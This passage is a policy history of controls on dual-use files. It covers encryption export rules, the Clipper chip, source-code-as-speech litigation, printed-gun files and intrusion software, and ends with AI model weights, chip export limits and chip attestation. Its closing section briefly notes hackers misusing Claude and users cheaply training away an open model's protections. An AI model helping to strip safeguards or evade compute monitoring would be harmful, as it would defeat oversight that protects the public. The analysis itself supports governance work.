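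*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) scheduled a symposium for 1977 that included several important papers on the new methods. An NSA employee warned the institute that presenting such work could break the export laws. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes the warning as unofficial and says the Stanford researchers consulted their university's lawyers and went ahead. The NSA also had a secrecy order placed on a patent application by a University of Wisconsin professor, but officials lifted it after protests. Vermeer reports that the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research.

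The NSA then turned to persuasion, hoping that a committee of the American Council on Education, a universities' association, would recommend legal limits on research and publication similar to the "born classified" rule for nuclear data. In 1981 the committee recommended only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA for comment before publishing. Some did, but the practice soon faded.

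Vermeer counts this period as an early success, because universities accepted that the NSA had a legitimate interest in their work. Diffie and Landau call the attempt to control research "a dramatic failure". The two judgements can be reconciled, because researchers were willing to listen to the NSA, but voluntary review gave it no power over authors who disagreed or lived abroad. Export licences gave it much more power over companies with products to sell.

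### What an extra bit is worth

Someone who intercepts an encrypted message can try every possible key until one produces readable text. Each bit of a key is 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, and each added bit doubles the search. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so the search takes 2<sup>16</sup> (65,536) times as long.

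Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of 1992 could break a 40-bit key in about a month. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, demonstrated a machine that tested about 90 billion DES keys a second and had cost less than $250,000. It found a DES key in 56 hours. The table shows how long it would take to try every key at each of these speeds. On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of them.

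| Key length | Possible keys | At the speed of a 1992 personal computer | At the speed of the 1998 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits (export limit from 1992) | 1.1 trillion | 1 month | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits (DES) | 72 thousand trillion | 5,500 years | 9 days |
| 64 bits | 18 million trillion | 1.4 million years | 6.5 years |
| 80 bits (Clipper chip) | 1.2 trillion trillion | 92 billion years | 430,000 years |
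| 128 bits | 340 trillion trillion trillion | 26 trillion trillion years | 120 billion billion years |

These figures apply only to well-designed ciphers with no shortcut for breaking them, because a long key does not fix a bad design. They also apply only to ciphers in which both sides share one key. Public-key systems need much longer keys for the same protection.

The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of cryptographic software. Companies could get quick approval to export products that used either of two RSA ciphers with keys of no more than 40 bits. The month of protection this gave was too short for personnel records or the plans for a new product. But even this weak encryption could have troubled the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment has to select which messages to record within a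 fraction of a second, and it cannot search the text of encrypted ones. If few people encrypt, the agency can record every encrypted message it finds, so it had a reason to want encryption to be rare as well as weak.

No American law limited the encryption that people could use within the United States, but the export controls affected them too. Diffie and Landau write that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market cost money, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers would realize that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold the weaker product everywhere, although Netscape, which made an early web browser, offered two versions. Diffie and Landau argue that limiting encryption within the United States became at least as much the purpose of the controls as limiting it abroad.

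### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced what it called a voluntary programme to improve telephone privacy while meeting the needs of the police, according to *Codes, Keys, and Conflicts* (1994), a report for the ACM, the main American association of computer scientists. The programme relied on key escrow, in which a third party keeps a copy of a key and releases it only under agreed conditions. Telephone makers would install a chip named Clipper, which used a secret cipher designed by the NSA. The cipher's 80-bit key had about 17 million times as many possible values as a DES key.

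Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. The government split that key into two parts, each useless without the other. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the Commerce Department, would hold one part and an office of the Treasury Department the other. When two people made a secure call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key for that conversation. The chip then encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its permanent key and sent it along with the call and the serial number.

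Police with legal authority for a wiretap would record the call, read the chip's serial number with special equipment, and ask both agencies for their parts of the chip's key. They could then combine the two parts to unlock the temporary key, and use that to decrypt the conversation. A single corrupt official could not do this. But both agencies belonged to the executive branch, as did the FBI and the NSA, so the arrangement did little to reassure people who distrusted the government as a whole. In a Time/CNN poll of March 1994, 80 per cent of respondents opposed the chip after pollsters described it to them.

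The cipher's secrecy added to the distrust because most experts could not check it. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw that let a technically capable user defeat the access mechanism and still use the strong cipher. The chip might therefore have given careful criminals better encryption than they had before, without escrow. Foreign companies and governments objected that American agencies would hold the keys to their telephones.

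The government adopted Clipper as an official standard in February 1994, but few outside the government bought the equipment. The scheme was voluntary, so anyone who worried about wiretaps could choose another product. A compulsory scheme might have avoided this problem, but officials never seriously tried to persuade Congress to regulate encryption at home.

For several years afterwards, the government promoted versions in which private companies could hold the spare keys. It called these "key recovery" because "key escrow" had a bad reputation. Some businesses wanted spare keys in case an employee lost the key to important files. They had much less use for keys to telephone calls that had already ended, which were the keys the police most wanted.

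### Code in print and on disk

In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail. Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. A federal grand jury in California investigated whether he had exported a munition without a licence, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 and gave no reason.

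Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the prosecutors' decision. MIT Press had printed PGP's source code, the text that programmers write and read, in a typeface that a computer could easily scan. The government did not try to stop the book. The book also made the export rule look odd, since a foreigner could legally buy the printed code and turn it back into a working program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997.

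Philip Karn, an engineer, tested the same distinction in court. The State Department let him export a book containing encryption code but not a diskette containing the same code. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington sided with the government. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judge accepted that officials cared about the diskette's usefulness to foreign intelligence targets, not the ideas on it. Karn argued that the ciphers were already available abroad, but the judge treated this as a disagreement over foreign policy and declined to settle it.

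As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein noticed that the export rules controlled encryption but not hash functions, which condense data into a short fingerprint. He wrote a program called Snuffle to show that almost anyone could build a cipher around a hash function, partly to make the distinction look absurd. The code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until one was added. The State Department told him that he needed a licence to export the code, a plain-English version of it and his academic paper. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department dropped its claim that the paper needed one.

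A district judge ruled for Bernstein, and on 6 May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations, so the Constitution protects it as speech. A rule that makes them seek permission before publishing is a prior restraint, which courts accept only with strict procedural limits, and the export rules had almost none. Officials could refuse any licence they thought inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once a case went to the president, and no court could review a refusal.

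The government had argued that source code differs from a recipe because it can make a computer do something without informing anybody. The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it is useful. Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought the majority gave too little weight to the code's function, since most people use encryption code to protect their messages and hardly anyone reads it for its ideas. His argument has some force for a finished product but is harder to apply to Snuffle, which did not work as written. The majority expressly left open whether object code, the machine-readable form that runs, counts as speech.

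The Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion in the case the same year it was issued, though people still cite it as having established that code is speech. The court's brief order of 30 September, *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but new export rules came out before the rehearing, which never took place. Bernstein (2003), in *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold*, announced that the district judge had dismissed the suit without deciding whether the new rules were constitutional. She had relied on a government lawyer's assurances that officials would not enforce several parts of them.

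Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won the ruling that lasted. He wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy if it contained controlled software. In *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that national security could outweigh this protection if the government showed that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it. The court sent the case back for review under the new rules without deciding whether the government had shown this.

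The Supreme Court heard neither case. *Junger* still binds the federal courts of four states on the narrow point that source code is protected speech. No appeals court ruling that is still in force decides whether the government may require a licence to publish source code.

### From key length to customers

In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce normally considers whether foreign companies sell a comparable product, but the new rules barred it from doing so for encryption. They also gave the Justice Department a vote on policy. The licensing staff moved to Commerce along with the work, so companies had reason to doubt that much would change.

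As part of the transfer, the government let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation's machine had broken DES, the government dropped that condition and made 56-bit exports much easier. By then many customers wanted 128 bits, which cost them almost nothing extra.

American diplomats still hoped to keep some limit on encryption by getting other countries to adopt it too. In December 1998 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but each could apply the limit as it wished. Europeans then learned more about ECHELON, an American-led network that intercepted commercial satellite traffic. This gave governments that had disagreed about encryption a common reason to want protection from American surveillance,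 and European policy began to diverge from American policy.

On 16 September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that most export decisions would no longer depend on key length. Under rules published on 14 January 2000, companies could export retail encryption products of any strength to nearly every country after a single technical review. They could also sell most other encryption products to foreign businesses. Programmers could post freely available source code if they notified the government. The main exceptions were seven countries that the United States regarded as sponsors of terrorism.

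According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, officials still reviewed products before sale, received reports after export, and could refuse to license strong encryption for foreign governments and armies. The retail category also excluded equipment for protecting large communications networks. The government had therefore stopped trying to separate civilian from military ciphers by their strength, and looked at the customer instead. This was a sensible retreat, since national communications systems were the NSA's main targets and software for ordinary users was already beyond its reach.

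### Why the government gave way

In June 1999, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used ciphers stronger than DES (*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, 1999). The total had risen by 149 since December 1997, and the researchers found that foreign products were, on average, comparable in quality to American ones. *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products*, a web page from CSPRI, the computer security institute at the researchers' university, says the survey "arguably" changed the export rules.

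Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of the work. That need not make the count wrong, but the number of products is weak evidence of how many people bought them. A 1996 government study, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets, and that customers could not judge a product's real strength and sometimes chose a foreign one because its label looked better. Schneier (1999), in *International Cryptography*, complained that officials had first denied that foreign products existed and then, when surveys found hundreds, dismissed them as no good.

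The best evidence of commercial harm concerns Brokat, a German company. It entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers, and within about four years it had half the European market. Encryption brought in a tenth or less of its revenue, so American companies lost much more than encryption sales. But one company's success cannot show how much American companies lost in total, and the National Research Council warned in 1996 that ending export controls would not by itself guarantee foreign markets for American products.

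Foreign competition also cannot explain why the government retreated in 1999 and not earlier, since the same researchers had been counting foreign products since 1993. Pressure from Congress fits the timing better. A House bill to relax the controls gained 258 co-sponsors, a majority, but overriding the president's expected veto would have taken about 290 votes. Five committees approved versions of the bill, two of which would have kept strict controls. Diffie and Landau believe the administration acted first to keep the power to set the rules. They also note that Vice President Gore was running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

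The courts added to this pressure. The Ninth Circuit panel had ruled for Bernstein four months before the announcement, and if the government had lost in the Supreme Court, its control over all published source code might have ended. The new rules let the government ask judges to set aside the pending cases. Litigation probably affected the rules for source code more than those for commercial products, which the *Bernstein* ruling did not directly address.

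Support for the controls had weakened within the government too. During the 1990s officials increasingly defended the controls as a way to catch criminals, and their proposals came to resemble police wiretaps, with a court order for each suspect. The intelligence agencies needed to search foreign traffic in bulk, so they had less to gain from these proposals and argued for them less. The armed forces wanted to buy cheaper commercial software, and companies were unlikely to build good security into it if they could not then export it.

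### Delay, and weaknesses that outlived the rules

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the controls, think the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years. For much of that time, though, few businesses wanted encryption, so there was little demand to hold back. Vermeer, who treats the case as a warning for AI governance, concludes that the controls very likely limited the spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users, who worried the intelligence agencies most, could still get it.

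The controls probably had more effect on people who never thought about encryption and used whatever came with their software. Nobody knows how long the controls delayed encryption by default, though a delay of several years during the 1990s seems plausible. They cannot account for all of the time that followed. WhatsApp finished encrypting all its users' messages in 2016, and encrypted pages reached half of those loaded in the Firefox browser only in early 2017. Most of that wait came after the rules had changed, when website owners still had to pay for certificates and many saw no need for them.

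Some of the weak ciphers also remained in use. To serve foreign customers, programmers had built "export-grade" options, including public keys of only 512 bits, into the software that browsers and websites use to set up a secure connection, and many never removed them. In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK, in which someone between a browser and a website could make them use such a key and then break it. More than a third of the websites that offered encryption were vulnerable.

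Two months later another team described a similar attack, Logjam. After a week of preparatory computing, an attacker could break an individual connection in about a minute. The same preparation worked against many sites because 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same 512-bit number. The team estimated that this exposed 7 per cent of the million most popular websites that used encryption.

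These studies measured how many sites were open to attack, not how many had been attacked, and companies soon issued fixes. Software makers are also partly to blame, since they had had fifteen years to remove options that no law required. But the flaws would not have existed without the export limits, and they harmed Americans as well as foreigners. Vermeer mentions a related weakness that researchers disclosed in 2023 in TETRA, a radio system used by police and emergency services in many countries.

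### Demands for access in 2026

Democratic governments have largely stopped trying to keep strong encryption from the public. They now more often ask the companies that provide it to maintain a means of access like the one Clipper would have provided. The main obstacle is end-to-end encryption, in which only the users hold the keys, so a company that receives a warrant has nothing readable to hand over.

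Britain has gone further than most countries. The Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers secretly order a company to maintain the ability to remove its encryption. In early 2025 newspapers reported such an order to Apple, covering customers' encrypted backups worldwide. In response, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. That August the American director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop its demand, but in October newspapers reported a new order limited to British users.

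The European Commission published a plan for lawful access to data in June 2025 and promised a separate technology roadmap on encryption for 2026. In 2022 it had also proposed letting authorities order messaging companies to search for images of child sexual abuse, even in encrypted messages. In November 2025 the member governments agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning, but they still had to reach a compromise with the European Parliament.

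Police have a serious complaint about encryption, because a search that a court approved for good reasons may produce nothing anyone can read. Opponents reply that any means of access built for the police will eventually be used by someone else. A strong example came in 2024, when American officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. A 1994 law had required telephone companies to make such wiretaps possible. In December 2024, American cybersecurity officials advised people at risk to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

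The British order also shares a weakness with Clipper, because a criminal who wants an encrypted backup can use another company's software. The police can fairly answer that many criminals are careless. But customers had to switch on the feature Apple withdrew, and a criminal careful enough to do that may well find a replacement.

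## Files that carry the capability: printed guns and intrusion software

Encryption code worried governments because it let people hide their messages. People can use other files to do harm more directly. A 3D printer builds objects from thin layers of plastic or metal, and with the right file it can make most of a gun. Intrusion software breaks into somebody else's phone or computer. Designing a gun file or an intrusion program takes skill, but copying one costs nothing, and the person who uses it can know much less than the designer did.

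### The Liberator

In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, fired a single-shot plastic pistol he called the Liberator, and his group, Defense Distributed, posted the files for it online. People downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down while officials decided whether they were technical data on weapons. Under the department's rules, posting such data where foreigners could download it counted as an export and needed a licence.

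Defense Distributed complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites, so the order did little to limit the supply of Liberators. The gun was also a poor weapon. Police in New South Wales, Australia, printed two that month, and one burst when they fired it.

The group sued in 2015. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, voted two to one against suspending the rule while the case continued. The majority reasoned that a delay would harm the group only temporarily, whereas any files it published would stay online forever, even if it later lost. Judge Warren had reasoned similarly about the hydrogen bomb article in 1979. The argument was weaker for the Liberator because anyone who wanted its files could already find them.

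In June 2018 the State Department settled, although it had won every round so far. It agreed to let Defense Distributed publish the files and paid nearly $40,000 of the company's costs. The files went back up in late July, and several states asked a federal judge in Seattle to intervene. On 31 July he blocked the part of the settlement that allowed publication. Appeals judge Krause (2026) recounts in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the company then mailed the files to customers on USB drives until November.

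### A licence for a published file

The government was meanwhile moving most non-automatic guns from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. Commerce normally exempts published information from its controls, so under its draft rule of May 2018, a gun file would have been exempt as soon as somebody posted it. The draft drew nearly 3,000 comments, many from people alarmed by this. The final rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2020), controlled certain gun files even after publication and kept the exemption for nearly everything else.

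The exception covers files on the internet that a 3D printer or computer-controlled cutting machine can use directly to make a complete gun, or its frame or receiver, the part that American law treats as the gun itself. These files stay under licence even after someone posts them. Books and magazines on gun-making are not controlled, and Americans may still pass the files to one another by hand or by post inside the country.

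The Commerce Department conceded that printed guns had little military value. It defended the exception by arguing that unrestricted files could help terrorists and traffickers abroad, and that the internet made the files unusually easy to spread without trace. Opponents replied that information on making guns was already widely available. The department answered that it was regulating what a file could make a machine do, and that people remained free to discuss the ideas in it.

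That distinction is hard to apply because the rule's two example formats, G-code and AMF, need different amounts of conversion. G-code consists of instructions for moving a machine, but an AMF file describes a shape, and the user normally has to run a program to turn the shape into instructions. Hobbyists mostly share files that describe shapes. How much the rule covers therefore depends on how much conversion a file can need and still count as "ready" to officials.

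On 6 March 2020, three days before the transfer was due to take effect, the states won another injunction that kept gun files under the State Department. The Ninth Circuit overturned it in April 2021, holding that Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. A notice in the Federal Register (2021) then directed publishers with questions to Commerce. The exception is still in the regulations, according to the government's online edition (eCFR).

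The exclusion for published material is therefore a policy choice. Officials wrote it, and in 2020 they narrowed it for one kind of file without a new law from Congress. They could do the same for other files, although a publisher could still challenge the change under the First Amendment. A publisher who wants to avoid the licence has to keep foreigners from getting the files. Defense Distributed now does this, according to Krause, by screening visitors to its website and refusing files to people outside the United States.

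### New Jersey's ban

The company also refuses people in New Jersey who lack a federal firearms licence. In November 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give anyone in the state a digital model that "may be used" to program a printer to make a gun or its parts. The law exempts models given to registered or licensed gun manufacturers, and it applies wherever the sender is. Delaware adopted a similar ban in 2021, and Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site, mentions similar legislation elsewhere.

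Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, argued that New Jersey was punishing speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled against them. Judge Krause, writing for all three judges, accepted that the First Amendment can cover computer code but held that it does not cover code with no expressive purpose or use. To decide whether code is covered, judges have to look at the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys.

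The Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use. She thought a gun file might be closer to an aeronautical chart, which courts have treated as a product even though it conveys information. In her view, robbing a bank is not speech, even if onlookers learn how to do it by watching.

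The judges never decided whether the Liberator files were expressive, because the plaintiffs did not explain in their complaint what the various files were or how people used them, and had turned down a chance to add those facts. Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun-control group that supported New Jersey in the case, therefore overstates the ruling when it says that it confirms states may restrict these files. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) more accurately describes the dismissal as resting largely on technicalities, though the test the court announced will make later challenges harder. A designer who shares an editable drawing so that other designers can improve it might still pass that test.

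New Jersey could also win under the older view that code is speech. In 2001 the Second Circuit, in New York, accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did.

The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more". The court ordered New Jersey to respond by 26 October, a step that a single justice can prompt (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). By the end of November, the court did not appear to have said whether it would hear the case.

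### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

In 2011, protesters who entered an Egyptian security headquarters found a European company's offer to sell spyware called FinFisher to the government. Researchers later found FinFisher and a rival product from the Italian company Hacking Team on the devices of dissidents and journalists in several countries. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added such systems to their control list.

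The entry defines intrusion software as software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and either extracts or alters data, or makes a program follow outside instructions. Members controlled the systems that generate, deliver, operate or communicate with this software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because a traveller with an infected phone would then have been an exporter.

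The European Union applied the entry from the end of 2014. The United States published a draft rule in May 2015 that would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. Officials would normally have refused licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the software's maker.

Security researchers objected that the draft covered their work. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher usually writes a small program that exploits it and explains how the program works. That explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software under the draft. An American who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to tell the company about it, and another to discuss it with a foreign colleague in the same office. The draft also covered the tools that firms use to test customers' defences through authorised attacks, because those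 tools generate and deliver exploits. Google said it might need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

Delay would have mattered more here than it does for pressure gauges, because attackers often begin to exploit a flaw within days of learning about it, and an American export licence can easily take a month. The draft also excluded published information, so it would have been legally easier to announce a dangerous flaw publicly than to report it privately to the one company that could fix it.

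Officials replied that they did not want to control bug reports, but the wording of the entry mattered more than their intentions. There was already some evidence that it discouraged legitimate research. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers demonstrate flaws so that manufacturers can fix them, citing the difficulty of complying with Japan's version of the entry.

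Commerce dropped the draft, and American diplomats went back to Wassenaar. In December 2017 the members narrowed the wording on operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control". They also exempted technology exchanged to report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or to respond to an attack. The same exploit can now be exempt when a researcher sends it to the manufacturer but require a licence when the researcher sells it to a broker. The exemption resembles the purpose test in the chemical weapons treaty.

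The United States finally issued its own rule in October 2021, effective the following March. A new licence exception lets companies send most of the listed items to most customers without applying for a licence. It excludes embargoed countries and many foreign government buyers, and it does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that the customer will break into systems without permission. The rule still does not cover published software, so anyone may download the free tools that both testers and criminals use. Commerce controls gun files even when they are published but exempts published hacking tools, probably because defenders depend on them every day.

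### How far each control extended

| Who or what | Printed-gun files | Intrusion software |
|---|---|---|
| First publisher | Defense Distributed took its files down in 2013 and 2018, and now screens recipients | Free to publish under American export rules |
| Large hosts | Thingiverse, a library of printable designs, agreed in 2025 to improve its detection of gun files | GitHub, which hosts software, removes some exploits while attackers are using them |
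| Commercial sellers | Few matter, because most designs are free | Licensing has stopped or hampered several |
| Users | Courts in Japan and Britain have jailed people for making the guns | Hacking laws apply whatever software the hacker used |
| Existing copies | Still on file-sharing sites | Still in circulation |

The controls work best on people who can be identified and located and who have something to lose. Hacking Team needed the Italian government's permission to sell abroad, and in 2016 the government revoked the general licence that had let it do so freely. FinFisher's German companies became insolvent in 2022 during a criminal investigation, and prosecutors later charged four former managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence.

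Neither kind of control can do much once copies of a file are circulating. In July 2015 a hacker published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, and within days criminals were using an exploit from the leak to attack ordinary computers. Gun designers learned to publish without identifying themselves. In 2020 a German using a pseudonym released the design for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon far better than the Liberator and meant for people in countries where even gun parts are hard to buy. Volunteers have hosted and revised the design since, and police and reporters have found copies of the gun in Europe and among rebels in Myanmar.

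New South Wales went further than the American rules in 2015 by making it a crime to possess files for printing guns without authority. Police can use such a law if they find the files while searching a computer for another reason, but they cannot easily discover who has them otherwise. Most prosecutions start when police find a printed gun or investigate its maker for other crimes.

American governments can also regulate physical gun parts, though these rules face their own constitutional challenges. A federal judge struck down Delaware's ban on unfinished frames in September 2026, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*.

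### Recovered guns and spyware sales

American police recovered and traced 27,490 suspected home-made guns in 2023, up from 1,629 in 2017, according to federal figures. These totals are a poor measure of printing because they include guns assembled from kits, which probably account for most of them. Everytown asked police in about twenty cities specifically about printed guns and found that the number recovered rose from just over 30 in 2020 to more than 300 in 2024. Some of that rise may come from officers learning to recognise printed frames, which can be hard to spot because many such pistols have factory-made barrels and slides. One of these pistols drew wide attention in December 2024, when police said the man arrested for killing the insurance executive Brian Thompson had been carrying a partly printed gun.

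These numbers don't show whether the file rules have kept any guns from being made. The totals stayed small for years while copies of the files were easy to find, so something else must have held printing back. In the United States, the most likely explanation is that a criminal could get a better gun with less effort. The rules may still discourage a curious teenager who would download a file from a well-known website but wouldn't search for it elsewhere, though no study seems to have measured this effect.

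Evidence on spyware is no better, because buyers and sellers keep their contracts secret. In 2017 a group of European news organisations asked governments about their export licences for surveillance technology. Those that answered had approved at least 317 and refused 14. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington research institute, found that at least 74 governments had obtained commercial spyware or phone-cracking tools between 2011 and 2023. The Atlantic Council listed 435 companies, investors and other participants in the market in 2024 and 561 a year later. Some of the additions were older firms that the researchers had only just found, so the longer list does not prove that sales grew, though it gives no sign that they fell.

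The effect of a licensing system also depends on what the licensing government wants. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement but has adopted its control lists, and it approved foreign sales of Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Researchers found Pegasus on the phones of journalists and opposition politicians in several of the countries that had bought it. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List, which cut it off from most American technology. Israel then reportedly reduced the number of countries where its firms could sell such products from 102 to 37. NSO came close to defaulting on its debts, but other companies continued to sell spyware.

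## What can be controlled when AI weights are downloadable

The weights of an AI model are also a file that anyone can copy, and they have far more uses than a gun design or a spyware program. A company that runs a model on its own servers can act against misuse. In September 2025, for example, Anthropic noticed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state were using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and it closed their accounts. If the hackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, its developer could not have seen their requests or cut them off.

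After release, a developer can no longer recall copies, log their use or make anyone install a safer version. This lack of control is also part of what makes open-weight models appealing. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can build on them reliably because no provider can change or withdraw them.

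Users can also train away a model's built-in protections, usually quickly and cheaply. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that hosted models share this weakness if their providers let customers fine-tune them, though a provider can inspect the training examples and stop the job. Licence terms do little to prevent misuse. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that people in China used Meta's open models for military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade. Most of the useful controls therefore come before release.

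### Chips and data centres

Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Few companies can make these chips, and governments can stop shipments of them at a border, which they cannot do with downloadable weights.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, along with the machines that make them. Since 2023 its main test has been total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, scores less than half that. Lower limits apply to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small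 area, because a buyer could otherwise get around the limit by combining many small chips.

American policy has both tightened and loosened the limits. In April 2025 the government began to require licences for the H20 too, and a few months later it agreed to grant them. That December President Trump said approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which scores more than three times the limit, if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. On the same day the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network dealing illegally in H100 and H200 chips. According to Gomes, the network used false shipping papers to trade at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025.

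Larger cases have followed. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro over about $2.5 billion in sales to a company in South-East Asia. They alleged that many of the servers went on to China and that the defendants set out dummy servers for inspectors to count, much as a nuclear operator might set out dummy fuel. The total scale of smuggling is poorly known. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

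Even one network can matter, because a good model needs fewer chips than the size of the industry suggests. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used about 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. That is roughly a tenth of its much less certain estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored only slightly higher on Epoch AI's index of general capability (150, compared with 148). $160 million buys about 5,300 chips at $30,000 each. If each chip ran at 400 trillion operations a second, a realistic speed for an H100, together they could perform the operations used to train Kimi K2.5 in about a month. This calculation excludes the many experiments that come before a final training run, and the network's chips probably went to several buyers.

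Gomes takes DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2025, as evidence that export controls alone cannot prevent capable models. The controls did not prevent R1, but DeepSeek had bought many of its chips legally before the rules tightened. Its founder complained in 2024 that the chip bans hurt the company more than a lack of money did. The controls seem to have slowed Chinese developers but not kept them far behind the frontier. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, usually without breaking export rules.

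Gomes would put some of the control inside the chip. In chip-level attestation, the manufacturer gives each chip a secret key, which the chip uses to sign statements about its location or the software it is running. To check a location, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip registered in Singapore could not pass this test from Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, unless somebody had extracted its key.

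A more ambitious proposal, FlexHEG, would add a tamper-resistant processor that could enforce rules, such as a limit on how much computing a chip does for an unapproved training run. Gomes accepts that chips already in use would lack these features and that the features could threaten civil liberties. Buyers may also refuse chips that have them. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking features or back doors, which Nvidia denied.

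These proposals are much better suited to controlling large training runs than to preventing the misuse of a finished model. Gomes himself writes that removing a model's protections takes negligible computing power, so a limit on computing power high enough to leave ordinary users unaffected would be too high to catch it.

Inspectors could easily find the biggest data centres, because they are large and use as much electricity as a city. They could count the chips inside, but they could not tell from the count what the chips were doing, since the same chips are used to train models and to answer customers' questions. The researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a partial solution in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights they were training, the developer would keep a log of the whole process, and inspectors would rerun short stretches of the training to check that the saved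 weights matched the log. No treaty yet provides for such inspections, and companies would worry about exposing their methods, as biotechnology firms did in 2001.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance*, published by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues in August 2025, describes several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) trained from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material relevant to biological weapons. The researchers used a list of technical terms to flag suspicious documents, then a small AI classifier to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

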